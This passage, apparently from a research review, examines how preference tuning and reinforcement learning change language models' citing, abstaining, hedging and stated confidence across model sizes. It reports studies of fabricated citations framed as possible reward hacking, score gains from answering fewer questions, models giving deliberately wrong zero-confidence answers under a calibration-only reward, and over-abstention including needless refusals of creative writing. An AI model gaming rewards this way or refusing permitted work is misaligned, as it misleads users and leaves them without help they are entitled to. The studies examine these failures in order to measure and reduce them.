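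For example, suppose a model automatically picks the first sentence on 90% of pairs and agrees with people on 60% of the rest. Its overall agreement is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 60% = 51%. If tuning cut the share of automatic choices from 90% to 40%, agreement would rise to 56% with no improvement in judgment. Something close to this happened to Llama 1B. Showing every pair in both orders would expose the bias. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* when they used language models to judge cited answers.

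Sampling could produce a similar illusion. Ando and Harada set the temperature to 1, so a model that gives one sentence a probability of 0.7 picks it 70% of the time. Suppose a model gives the human choice the higher probability on 60% of pairs, and that the higher probability is always 0.7. It will agree with people 54% of the time. If tuning raises 0.7 to 0.9 without changing which sentence gets the higher probability, agreement rises to 58%. Models whose probabilities start closer to 0.5 can gain more in this way, and Llama 1B may well have been one of them. Recording the two probabilities before and after tuning would show whether this happened.

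The training setup may also have suited some models better than others. Developers often use lower learning rates for larger models. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) lists a DPO learning rate of 0.000001 for a 1.4B model and one-fiftieth of that for a 6.9B model. For Llama 70B, a learning rate that suits Llama 1B could be too high, or the rank-16 adapter could be too small. Mistral Large did well with the listed settings, so they can't be bad for every large model.

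Choosing the best epoch was also unreliable, because with 100 validation pairs the standard error is 5 points, about as big as the gains. *ATTRICITE* (2026), which trained a 4B model to find the paper that a passage cites, also reports noisy validation accuracy, with 60 validation examples.

Llama 70B may have been harder to correct because it already had strong preferences, some of them contrary to people's, and DPO has trouble reversing pairs that the starting model ranks incorrectly. Mistral Large chose "citation needed" sentences only 2.5 points more often than people did, so it may have needed less correction. Mistral Small fits this explanation less well, since it overselected these sentences by less than Llama 3B did but still didn't improve.

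Another problem is that only one person judged each pair, so we don't know how often two people would agree, or the highest agreement a model could reach. If 70% of people would choose the same sentence in every pair, a perfect model would score 70%, and two random people would agree only 58% of the time. Related tasks suggest that these judgments are hard. In *WikiSQE*, humans recognised sentences with the "citation needed" label with 75.5% accuracy, against 67.0% for GPT-4. *Citation Needed* (2019) found that Wikipedia editors tended to mark too many sentences as needing a citation. But a limit on agreement probably doesn't explain why Llama 70B failed to improve, because Mistral Large scored about four points higher on the same kind of pairs.

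Ando and Harada report no repeat runs. *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages* (2026) trained every model three times with different random seeds and gave the standard deviations. If repeated runs of the same model varied by a standard deviation of two points, which is only a guess, the standard error on the gap between Llama 1B and Llama 70B would rise from 2.8 to about 4.0. The gap would then be 1.7 standard errors, which is much weaker evidence. Running each model several times would improve the experiment and take little compute, at least for the small models.

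### From choosing what to cite to citing correctly

A model can correctly judge which claims need a source and still invent the source. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked models with 8B to 72B parameters for citations in law, science and medicine. The fabrication rate was 4.8% for base models, which had only been pretrained, and 56.7% for post-trained ones. Asking explicitly for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models. Naboulsi cautions that this could reflect ordinary instruction-following, and that showing a reward caused it would require changing the reward during training.

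Preference data can easily miss bad citations. Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, without checking whether the sources existed. It preferred the post-trained output 86% of the time, mostly because that output contained more citations. By contrast, Hou and colleagues found that when people could open the sources, an answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 points less likely to win, other things equal, while a more varied set of sources made it 1.8 points more likely to win. A judge can't tell from the number or variety of citations whether a source supports the claim, so a developer who wants accurate citations has to build that check into the pairs or the reward.

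Several groups have used preference tuning to improve how models cite sources. They usually measure citation F1, which combines recall (how far the cited text supports the model's statements) with precision (how many of the citations are relevant). In *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) automatically generated 95,263 preference pairs, in which the rejected responses contained unsupported statements or irrelevant sources. Preference tuning raised a 13B model's citation F1 from 63.5 to 71.2 on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. SFT on the chosen responses alone lowered it to 61.4, although SFT did better than preference tuning on another set of questions.

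Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, got the training signal from the model itself. If r is a statement, C the whole document and E the sentences that the model cites, the reward is

$$\log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

The first term is high if the cited sentences alone make the statement likely, and the second is low if the statement becomes unlikely without them. The researchers sampled several sets of citations for each statement, paired the best with the original, and tuned an 8B model using SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. Citation F1 rose from 73.8 to 77.9. To discourage the model from citing more text, they padded the shorter rejected citations with random nearby sentences, but the average citation still grew from 83.5 to 105.7 tokens.

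Both studies tuned only one size of model, but *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) gave the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 the same two-stage training, whose second stage was preference tuning on fixed pairs. On ASQA, this stage added 6.2 points to the 7B model's citation F1 and 5.5 to the 13B model's. The smaller model also gained more on the other two sets of questions, with 10.8 points against 9.5 on one and 2.3 against 1.3 on the other. These differences between the gains are small, the models aren't far apart in size, and the 13B model still scored higher on all three sets after tuning.

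Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, tuned nine models across a wider range of sizes, from 0.5B to 8B. They used the same 19,000 pairs for each, training the models to cite retrieved documents correctly and to refuse when the documents didn't contain the answer. The table shows citation F1, averaged over their three sets of questions, for the two model families with several sizes.

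| Model | Prompted with examples | After SFT | After DPO | DPO minus SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.2 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.8 | 45.5 | 49.8 | +4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 42.4 | 48.8 | 55.4 | +6.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.0 | 59.3 | 61.4 | +2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5.2 | 49.4 | 59.0 | +9.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5 | 55.7 | 61.9 | +6.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.6 | 58.6 | 65.8 | +7.2 |

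The small Qwen models gained 35 and 43 points over their prompted scores, while the 7B Qwen model gained 8. Most of the small models' gains came from SFT, which taught them to write usable citations, something they had almost never done before. The extra gain from DPO had no consistent relation with size. It was largest at 3B and zero at 0.5B among the Qwen models, but largest at 1B among the Llama models.

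The 1B Llama's lead may also come partly from answering fewer questions. Song and colleagues measured citation quality only on the questions a model answered. After DPO, the 1B Llama answered 42% of the questions in ASQA, down from 64% after SFT, and 10% of a set of questions that call for long explanations, down from 21%. If it stopped answering the questions that were hardest to source, its citation score would rise even if its citing hadn't improved. Scoring only answered questions also distorts some prompted scores. For example, the prompted 8B Llama scored 86.5 on ASQA while answering only 1.5% of the questions.

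A large model can also gain a lot from this kind of training. Song and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on their SFT data, and its average citation F1 rose from 43.9 to 65.8. GPT-4o improved more than the 3B or 7B Qwen model did with SFT, and it ended level with the tuned 8B Llama. They didn't apply DPO to GPT-4o, so the result doesn't show how much preference tuning would have added.

There is less evidence from online reinforcement learning. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) compared search agents rewarded for right answers with agents also rewarded for citations at each step of the reasoning, using 4B and 30B models. At the context length used in training, the citation reward raised answer accuracy across four benchmarks by an average of 5.1 points for the 4B model and 2.6 for the 30B model. Those benchmarks measure whether the agent found the answer, so they don't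 show which model's citations improved more. The 30B model is also a mixture of experts, which uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, so the comparison is a poor test of the effect of size alone.

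## Experiments that train models to abstain

The first experiments in training models to abstain used SFT. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked a model every question in a training set and sorted the questions by whether its answer was right. They then fine-tuned it on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" to those it had got right and "I am unsure" to the rest. They tested this on OpenLLaMA 3B, LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B, and concluded that larger models improved more. TruthRL, which used online reinforcement learning, later seemed to show the opposite, with the largest models improving least. Most of the disagreement comes from how the two studies measured gains.

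### R-Tuning and other early SFT experiments

Zhang and colleagues trained models on short factual questions from ParaRel and multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. They tested each model on new questions from the same subjects and from other subjects. To compute their measure, average precision, they ranked each model's answers by confidence and averaged the share that were right as the cut-off moved down the list. Ranking the answers at random gives a score close to the model's overall accuracy, so a model can score higher by knowing more answers as well as by being more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. They compared R-Tuning with ordinary SFT on the same questions, not with the untuned model.

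| Test questions | 3B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same areas | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| ParaRel, other areas | +1.0 | −3.5 | +13.2 |
| MMLU, same areas | +0.8 | +0.9 | +16.9 |
| MMLU, other areas | −1.3 | +2.3 | +10.0 |

The table shows R-Tuning's average precision minus that of ordinary SFT, in points. Nearly all of the size effect comes from the 13B model, and some of it is due to a weak baseline at that size. On ParaRel questions from other areas, ordinary SFT scored 78.1 at 7B but 64.1 at 13B. If the 13B baseline had matched the 7B one, R-Tuning's 13-point lead would have disappeared.

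Zhang and colleagues also trained a variant that either answers or states its uncertainty instead. To measure how well the tuned model chose which questions to answer, they report the untuned model's accuracy on those questions. On MMLU questions from the same areas, the untuned 3B model got 21% of all questions right and 18% of the chosen ones, so the tuned model chose no better than chance. The figures were 27% and 41% for the 7B model, and 41% and 56% for the 13B model.

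Selection therefore improved between 3B and 7B and then levelled off, much like the AUROC Hu measured in untuned models. But the 3B model is from a different family, and it answered only about 140 of those questions. It also did much better on ParaRel, where the untuned model got 36% of all questions right and 71% of the selected ones. On MMLU, the 3B model was guessing, so it had little knowledge to select from.

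Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, proposed a measure better suited to comparing models of different sizes. They calculate the percentage of unknown questions on which a model abstains (prudence) and the percentage of known questions on which it abstains (over-conservativeness). Their honesty score is the average of prudence and 100 minus over-conservativeness. The two groups of questions count equally, so a small model gets no advantage from having more unknown ones. A model that always abstains and one that never abstains both score 50.

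With Llama 2 Chat 13B, Yang and colleagues raised the score from 50 to 60.6 just by telling the model in the prompt that it could decline. Their best SFT method reached 75.9, and the model abstained on 68% of unknown questions and 16% of known ones. To build the training data for this method, they sampled ten responses to each question, kept the right ones and replaced each wrong one with a refusal, so the mix of examples reflected how often the model was right. They report that their methods also work on smaller and larger models.

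*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* directly compares model sizes, but only on their final scores. It counts a question as known only if all ten sampled answers are right, and scores a model by the share of questions on which it answers correctly or abstains appropriately. After SFT, Llama 2 Chat 70B scored 5.8% higher than the 7B version. An untuned model that almost never abstains scores roughly the share of questions it knows. The 70B model probably knew more before tuning, so it could have gained less than the 7B model and still finished higher.

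SFT also made the 7B model refuse questions it could answer, and preference tuning with DPO reduced these refusals. To build the preference pairs, *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* applied SFT with half the data, then sampled the model's responses to questions in the other half. The training loss also included an SFT term, because with DPO alone the model sometimes failed to produce the refusal wording.

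### How TruthRL rewards abstention

Wei and colleagues used GRPO with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. If a group of G responses contains R right answers and W wrong ones, abstaining gains credit when

$$\frac{R-W}{G} < 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad W > R$$

This matches the 50% threshold for a penalty of λ = 1. The model never has to state a probability because the sampled responses give a rough estimate of it.

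Dividing each reward's difference from the group mean by the standard deviation strongly reinforces rare abstentions. If a group of eight contains one abstention, scored 0, and seven wrong answers, scored −1, the mean is −0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The abstention therefore gets an advantage of about 2.6, while each wrong answer gets about −0.4. With a binary reward, which gives −1 to anything except a right answer, all eight would score the same and the model would learn nothing from the group. When Wei and colleagues trained Llama 8B with a binary reward, abstentions soon fell almost to zero.

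Training used CRAG, with up to 50 web pages per question for the model to read, and another language model checked the answers. When a simple rule-based checker was used instead, the model got 3.6% of questions wrong and almost none right, and abstained on the rest. This is probably because the rules rejected right answers with unexpected wording, which made abstaining seem safer.

With the better checker, Llama 8B's share of right answers on CRAG rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, and its share of wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%. Its average truthfulness score across CRAG and three question sets it hadn't trained on rose from −16.4 to 25.6. Without documents to read, the average rose from −20.9 to 10.5, entirely because the model gave fewer wrong answers. The tuned model abstained on 84.5% of the hardest CRAG questions, which almost no method could answer, and got the rest wrong.

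But some of the gain on CRAG did not come from abstaining. The binary reward raised Llama 8B's truthfulness from 5.3 to 20.8, about half the gain from the full reward, probably because the model got better at finding answers in the documents. For Qwen 7B, the binary reward lowered truthfulness from 10.6 to 8.4, while the full reward raised it to 33.1. Llama 8B gained more from the full reward, but rewarding abstention separately from errors made a bigger difference to Qwen 7B.

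Before this training, Llama 8B also had some of the information it needed to abstain appropriately. Wei and colleagues sampled several responses to each question and took the most common one. As they sampled more, wrong answers became less common, and right answers and abstentions became more common. This may be because wrong guesses vary from one sample to the next, while "I don't know" stays the same and can win the vote. After ordinary SFT or training with the binary reward, the model almost never abstained, and voting reduced errors much less.

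### Gains from 3B to 70B

Wei and colleagues applied TruthRL to six models. The table shows their results on CRAG with retrieved documents. The changes were calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Truthfulness before | After | Gain | Change in share right | Relative fall in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.9 | 27.4 | 25.5 | +1.9 | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.3 | 37.2 | 31.9 | +7.8 | 55% |
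| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.1 | 40.6 | 8.5 | −0.6 | 34% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.3 | 21.9 | 22.2 | −7.0 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.6 | 33.1 | 22.5 | +1.4 | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 29.1 | 40.0 | 10.9 | +2.0 | 33% |

In the Llama family, the gain from tuning rose from 3B to 8B, then fell by almost three quarters at 70B. In the Qwen family, it was flat from 3B to 7B and about half as large at 32B. The largest model in each family still scored highest after tuning, but the tuned Llama 8B beat the untuned 70B, and the tuned Qwen 7B beat the untuned 32B. The relative reduction in wrong answers was also smaller for the largest models. Among the Qwen models, it shrank with each increase in size, though the 3B model achieved its 64% reduction partly by giving up right answers.

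The largest models gained less partly because they had fewer wrong answers to remove. But their gains were also smaller as a percentage of their initial share of wrong answers. From smallest to largest model, these percentages were 57%, 73% and 32% for Llama and 49%, 59% and 40% for Qwen.

All six models finished with 16% to 22% of their answers wrong, after starting at 26% to 45%. The reward itself could produce such a floor. With a penalty of 1, a model should answer a question it has a 60% chance of getting right, and it will get four in ten such questions wrong. Misleading documents and grading errors may also contribute. The large models started much closer to this floor, so they could improve less than their headroom suggests. Repeating the experiment with a higher penalty would show whether the floor moves.

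The pattern extends beyond CRAG. Averaged over all four question sets, Llama 70B gained 7.8 points and Llama 8B gained 42.0. However, the Llama models come from three different releases, so they differ in more than size. The Qwen models are a cleaner comparison because they all come from one release. Wei and colleagues give only one result per model, so the 0.3-point difference between Qwen 3B and 7B is too small to be meaningful, but the 11.6-point drop from 7B to 32B is probably more than ordinary variation between runs.

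### Online training and DPO

Wei and colleagues also compared training methods on Llama 8B. DPO raised the model's CRAG score only from 5.3 to 6.8 and didn't reduce the share of wrong answers. Iterative DPO, in which the latest model generates new preference pairs for each round, scored 12.9, 16.3 and 28.0 in the first three rounds but fell to 19.0 in the fourth. Online training reached 37.2.

They attribute DPO's weak result to its fixed data, but the pairs also taught a different rule. "I don't know" was the preferred response only when all 256 sampled answers to a question were wrong. For every other question, the pair set a right answer against a wrong one. If a model has a 2% chance of getting a question right, the probability that all 256 samples are wrong is

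$$0.98^{256} \approx 0.006$$

DPO would therefore almost always train the model to attempt this question, while the online reward would favour abstaining. A fairer test would make "I don't know" the preferred response whenever most of the sampled answers are wrong.

A size effect found with online rewards may not carry over to DPO, partly because DPO's preference pairs stay fixed while the model improves during training. In one test, Wei and colleagues rewarded abstention on questions the model couldn't answer before training. The final score fell from 37.2 to 32.7, which they attribute to the labels going out of date. This problem should be worst for models that learn to answer many more questions. Llama 8B's share of right answers rose by 7.8 points and Llama 70B's didn't rise, so online training may have had a bigger advantage over DPO at 8B than it would at 70B.

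Other differences could favour small models under DPO. Online training can't reward abstentions that a model never produces, which was the problem with Jha and colleagues' 2B model, but DPO supplies abstentions in its preference pairs. Labelling questions by what each model gets wrong would also give a larger model fewer abstention pairs. Wei and colleagues ran DPO only on the 8B model, so their results don't show the net effect of model size.

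### Abstaining too often

Training on one kind of question can make a model abstain on another. Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Before this training, the model got 83.0% of the problems right. After training with their version of R-Tuning, it abstained on 91.3% and got 2.4% right. After training with TruthRL instead, it abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

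The R-Tuning model appears to abstain far too often, but it may also have lost the ability to solve the problems. Ordinary SFT on the same data cut accuracy to 16.3%, even though that model almost never abstained. A model that weak should abstain on most problems. Both methods trained on final answers without the reasoning. A third method, SFT on the model's own reasoning, kept accuracy at 79.5%.

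Online rewards can cause over-abstention too, if the penalty for wrong answers is high. Mohamadi and colleagues applied their version of this training, Reinforced Hesitation, to a 1.7B model on logic puzzles. With no penalty, the model got about 15% wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties from 1 to 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong and abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything.

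Abstaining on every puzzle wasn't the best response to the penalty of 20, since it scores zero and the model trained with a penalty of 10 would have scored 0.56 per puzzle under the same penalty. Once every response in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and the model has nothing to learn from, so it can't easily recover. The model trained with a penalty of 10 nearly collapsed the same way, abstaining on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80 before falling back to 10% by step 300. Smaller models could be more prone to collapse because they produce fewer right answers, so answering is rewarded less often, but this experiment used only one size.

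The same researchers trained a 4B model on competition mathematics. Compared with no penalty, a penalty of 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25% and right answers from 88.6% to 87.6%. Truthfulness rose by about 4 points, less than half of Qwen 32B's gain on CRAG. The 4B model had little room to improve because it was already good at the task, so a small model doesn't always have more to gain.

Noise in the training labels also causes over-abstention. A lucky guess can get an unfamiliar question labelled as known, and a mistake can get a familiar one labelled as unknown. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict which questions the model would get right. They then applied SFT using only the quarter of the data on which the probe was most confident. Their main score, from 0 to 100, combines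 how well a model answers known questions with how well it abstains on unknown ones. For Qwen3 8B on TriviaQA, the most confident quarter gave 77.6 and the least confident quarter 73.2. R-Tuning gave 75.0, or 76.2 when limited to questions that the model got right or wrong in all ten samples.

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ | SimpleQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | +0.8 | −0.3 | +5.1 | +1.9 | +1.9 |
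| Qwen3 4B | +2.3 | +5.7 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | +2.6 | +2.9 | +0.5 | +0.7 | +1.7 |

The gain over R-Tuning on the four question sets in the table has no clear relation to model size. An and colleagues report better results than R-Tuning for the 1.7B and 4B models on all four sets, but the 1.7B model did slightly worse on Natural Questions. They didn't compare each size with its untuned model, so the table shows only whether cleaner data helps small models more than large ones.

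The experiments also varied the proportion of "I don't know" examples while keeping the amount of data fixed. A higher proportion led to fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. Small models usually get a higher proportion of these examples, so they may abstain more after tuning even if they are no better at deciding when to abstain.

SFT can also change how often a model abstains through the facts in its training answers. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, rewrote an instruction dataset to remove claims that the base model couldn't consistently recall, substituting a refusal when too little remained. They then asked the tuned models for biographies of 500 people:

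| Model | Claims supported, ordinary SFT | Claims supported, rewritten data | Refusals, ordinary SFT | Refusals, rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 36.0% | 56.2% | 4 | 252 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 37.3% | 47.3% | 3 | 120 |

The smaller model's share of supported claims rose about twice as much, but it also refused about twice as often, and the models come from different families. Both models made fewer supported claims in total, and the 4B model made about half as many as before. Some refusals were plainly unnecessary. The 4B model refused 30 of 541 prompts on an instruction-following test, and most of those 30 were requests for creative writing.

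Becker and colleagues then varied the share of known facts in the training answers, keeping 302 refusals and 1,777 other responses in every version. The 4B model refused 214 of the 500 biographies when the answers contained only known facts, but only 13 when they contained equal numbers of known and unknown facts. Answers containing unknown facts probably teach the model to answer whether or not it knows, which undermines the refusal examples.

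### Why R-Tuning and TruthRL seem to disagree about size

The table shows how much the R-Tuning variant that either answers or abstains improves on the untuned models' truthfulness scores. The scores are calculated from the paper's published results, assuming that the untuned models answered every question.

| Test questions | 3B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same areas | 56.8 | 56.1 | 49.6 |
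| ParaRel, other areas | 34.8 | 42.1 | 46.8 |
| MMLU, same areas | 54.3 | 45.8 | 23.5 |
| MMLU, other areas | 47.9 | 39.3 | 21.5 |

With TruthRL's measure and an untuned baseline, the smallest model gains the most on three of the four tests. Changing the measure and baseline therefore reverses most of R-Tuning's size effect, although this variant differs slightly from the main method.

The 3B model's large gains on MMLU don't show that it learned when to abstain. It answered only 6% of questions from the same areas and 2% from other areas, and was right on 22% and 25% of those, about what guessing would give. Abstaining on everything would have given slightly larger gains, of 57.6 and 49.1 points. On ParaRel questions from other areas, where the larger models were much better at choosing what to answer, the gain grew with model size.

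TruthRL never showed a model the right answer, whereas R-Tuning's main version trained the model on the correct answer to every question, including those it had got wrong. R-Tuning could therefore teach facts and answer formats as well as confidence. Ordinary SFT on the same answers raised the 3B model's accuracy on ParaRel from 36% to 61%.

The R-Tuning experiments stopped at 13B parameters, while TruthRL's gains began to shrink somewhere above 7B or 8B. Parameter counts understate the difference between the models tested, because older models usually know less than newer ones of the same size. Before tuning, LLaMA 13B got between 52% and 66% of the questions wrong on R-Tuning's four tests, compared with 27% for Qwen 32B on CRAG. The R-Tuning experiments therefore included no models with as little room to improve as those whose gains shrank under TruthRL.

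## Experiments that tune hedging, stated confidence and deference to the user

A model either abstains or answers, but it can hedge to express any degree of doubt. A developer can train hedging with preference pairs that give the same answer with different wording or different confidence numbers. In online reinforcement learning, the reward can depend on how well the stated number matches whether the answer was right.

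Preference tuning can make a model use more hedging words, improve its calibration or improve its discrimination, and it can have one of these effects without the others.

### LACIE: hedging for a listener

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, in *LACIE* (2024), trained models to sound confident only when they were right. They sampled ten responses from Mistral 7B to each of 10,000 trivia questions, with a prompt that asked the model to express its confidence. They then removed the answer from each response, and a listener model, also Mistral 7B, estimated the probability that it would accept the response. Without the answer, the listener had to rely on explicit markers such as "I'm not sure" and implicit ones such as an authoritative tone or an invented memory of seeing a film. A probability above 0.66, the median, counted as acceptance.

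Right answers that the listener accepts and wrong answers that it rejects share the top rank. Right answers that it rejects rank next, and wrong answers that it accepts rank last. Two responses to the same question can form a preference pair if their ranks differ, and the researchers used about 14,000 pairs for DPO.

One of their examples asks for Australia's first prime minister, who was Edmund Barton. If both responses name Alfred Deakin, the doubtful one ranks above the confident one, so the pair trains only the wording. A pair trains the fact if both responses sound confident but only one names Barton. The ranking also places a wrong answer above a right one when the listener rejects both, so some pairs may reward getting the question wrong.

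The table gives results on 1,000 new trivia questions, averaged over three training runs. AUROC and calibration error use the listener's acceptance probability as the measure of confidence.

| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Abstentions before | Abstentions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1% | 25% |
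| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 13% | 35% |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 13% | 33% |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 14% | 29% |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 3% | 8% |
| Llama 3 70B, chat | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 2% | 5% |

Discrimination and calibration improved in all six models. Among the Llama base models, AUROC rose by 0.27 for the 70B model and 0.15 for the 8B model. That difference is about four standard errors, based on the published figures, so the larger model very probably gained more. Among the chat versions, the 8B model gained slightly more (0.13 against 0.09), but the difference is only about one standard error. The differences in calibration gains are also too small to separate from noise.

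All the pairs came from Mistral 7B's responses, so every model trained on identical data and the comparison between sizes is unusually well controlled. But this also means the 70B model was trained to express doubt on questions the 7B model had got wrong, many of which the 70B model could probably have answered correctly. The 70B base model still had the biggest gain in discrimination.

Some of the improvement did not depend on the listener. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also tuned versions to favor right answers over wrong ones, regardless of wording. This raised AUROC to 0.65 for the 70B base model, almost half of its full gain, and to 0.71 for the 8B chat model, nearly all of its gain.

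The counts of hedging words cover only Mistral 7B. In a hand-checked sample of 100 responses, the tuned model hedged more when it was wrong and added slightly more detail when it was right. In a test with human readers, which left out questions they could answer themselves, people accepted 32 wrong answers from the model before tuning and 17 after. The number of right answers they accepted went from 31 to 30. Part of the drop in accepted wrong answers may come from abstentions, which became much more common after tuning even though no training response was an abstention.

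### Matching stated confidence to internal confidence

*Direct Confidence Alignment* (Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to match a model's stated confidence to its token probabilities. The model answered multiple-choice questions with a letter and a percentage, and its internal confidence was the probability it gave to that letter. If it wrote "B, 80%" but gave B a probability of 97%, the original response became the rejected one and a copy with the number changed to 97% became the chosen one. The method ignored whether B was correct, so it can make stated confidence match token probability without improving calibration.

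Averaged over four sets of questions, the gap between stated and internal confidence shrank for only one of three models, Gemma 2 9B, from 9.9 to 5.0 points. It grew from 23.0 to 48.9 points for Mistral 7B and from 38.7 to 44.0 for Llama 3.2 3B. The rank correlation between the two kinds of confidence rose from 0.34 to 0.42 for Gemma and fell for the other two models.

Zhang and colleagues point out that both of Gemma's confidence measures were already mostly between 90% and 100% before tuning. Most of the chosen numbers were therefore in that range, and the model may have learned to state a high number every time. For the other models, the cause may be that the DPO loss can fall without the chosen response becoming more likely. Training may have moved probability from the original number to a third number instead of the intended one.

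The errors of the tuned Mistral model fit that explanation. On a reading-comprehension set, its average gap was 52 points and the standard deviation of the gap was 23, so its stated confidence was off in the same direction by at least 47 points on average. The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of size, because its three models come from three families. It also provides little evidence about either kind of improvement in confidence, because it didn't measure hedging words or compare confidence with accuracy.

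### A scoring rule as the reward

Where right answers are available, the reward can score the confidence number directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, the reward is

$$R = c-(q-c)^2$$

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of 0.6, it earns 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 when right and −0.6² = −0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. If it states 0.9, it earns 0.99 or −0.81, for an average of 0.27. In general, an answer with probability p of being right and stated confidence q earns p² − (q − p)² on average, which is highest when q = p.

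If the model honestly states its probability p of being right, its average reward is p². This rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Without the correctness term, the model could earn a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues rewarded calibration alone across the whole response, accuracy fell to zero.

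Some scoring rules that reward honest confidence can't replace the squared one. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 10% chance of being right scores −0.23 on average even with honest confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. In a toy prediction task with high uncertainty, a model trained with the logarithmic penalty gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. The problem didn't appear on ordinary factual questions, where the logarithmic version was only slightly worse than the squared one.

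The main experiment used Qwen2.5 7B and questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed some of the relevant paragraphs during training so that the model would often lack the information it needed.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
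| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

Correctness training alone reduced calibration error because an overconfident model's error falls when it is right more often, but the trained model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. RLCR improved both measures with almost no loss of accuracy. On six other question sets, it reduced calibration error from the untuned model's 0.40 to 0.21 and raised AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, from 0.54 to 0.68.

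Calibration error and AUROC don't always improve together. On HotpotQA, the token probabilities of the model trained only for correctness had an AUROC of 0.72, higher than that of RLCR's stated confidence, but a calibration error of 0.36. With another model, OLMo 2 7B, RLCR cut calibration error from 0.79 to 0.09 but raised AUROC only from 0.55 to 0.58.

Training a model to abstain didn't teach it to state confidence nearly as well as training it with the squared penalty. Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, then asked it to give its confidence as a number. Its calibration error was 0.31 and its AUROC was 0.61. An abstention reward only trains the model to judge whether its confidence is above or below a threshold, whereas the squared penalty distinguishes a confidence of 0.6 from one of 0.9.

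All the models trained with RLCR had 7B or 8B parameters, so the results can't show an effect of size. The closest evidence comes from separate classifiers trained to predict whether an answer was right. The 0.5B and 1.5B classifiers did better when their input included the model's written analysis of its own uncertainty, while the 7B classifier did about as well without it. Small models may benefit more from having doubts spelled out in their input, but the experiment didn't test how size affects learning to express doubt.

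### Faithful confidence in small models

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), Liu, Caciularu and colleagues at Yale and Google Research aimed to make a model's stated confidence match how consistently it answers. A model that gives the same answer almost every time should sound sure, even if the answer is wrong. Their method, RLMF, has two stages.

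In the first stage, the model learns to attach a confidence number to each sentence. After supervised fine-tuning to teach the format, it trains on 2,000 factual questions from PopQA. To choose them, the researchers have the model score how well its hedging matches its confidence on each question, then take the 1,000 questions with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest. The largest part of the reward is one minus the squared gap between the stated number and the model's consistency across samples. Smaller parts reward accuracy, calibration and format.

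RLMF adds another step to GRPO. For each response, the model predicts what share of its confidence numbers are faithful, meaning within 0.1 of its measured consistency. If F_pred is the prediction and F_gold the true share, then

$$Z = 1-(F_{\mathrm{pred}}-F_{\mathrm{gold}})^2$$

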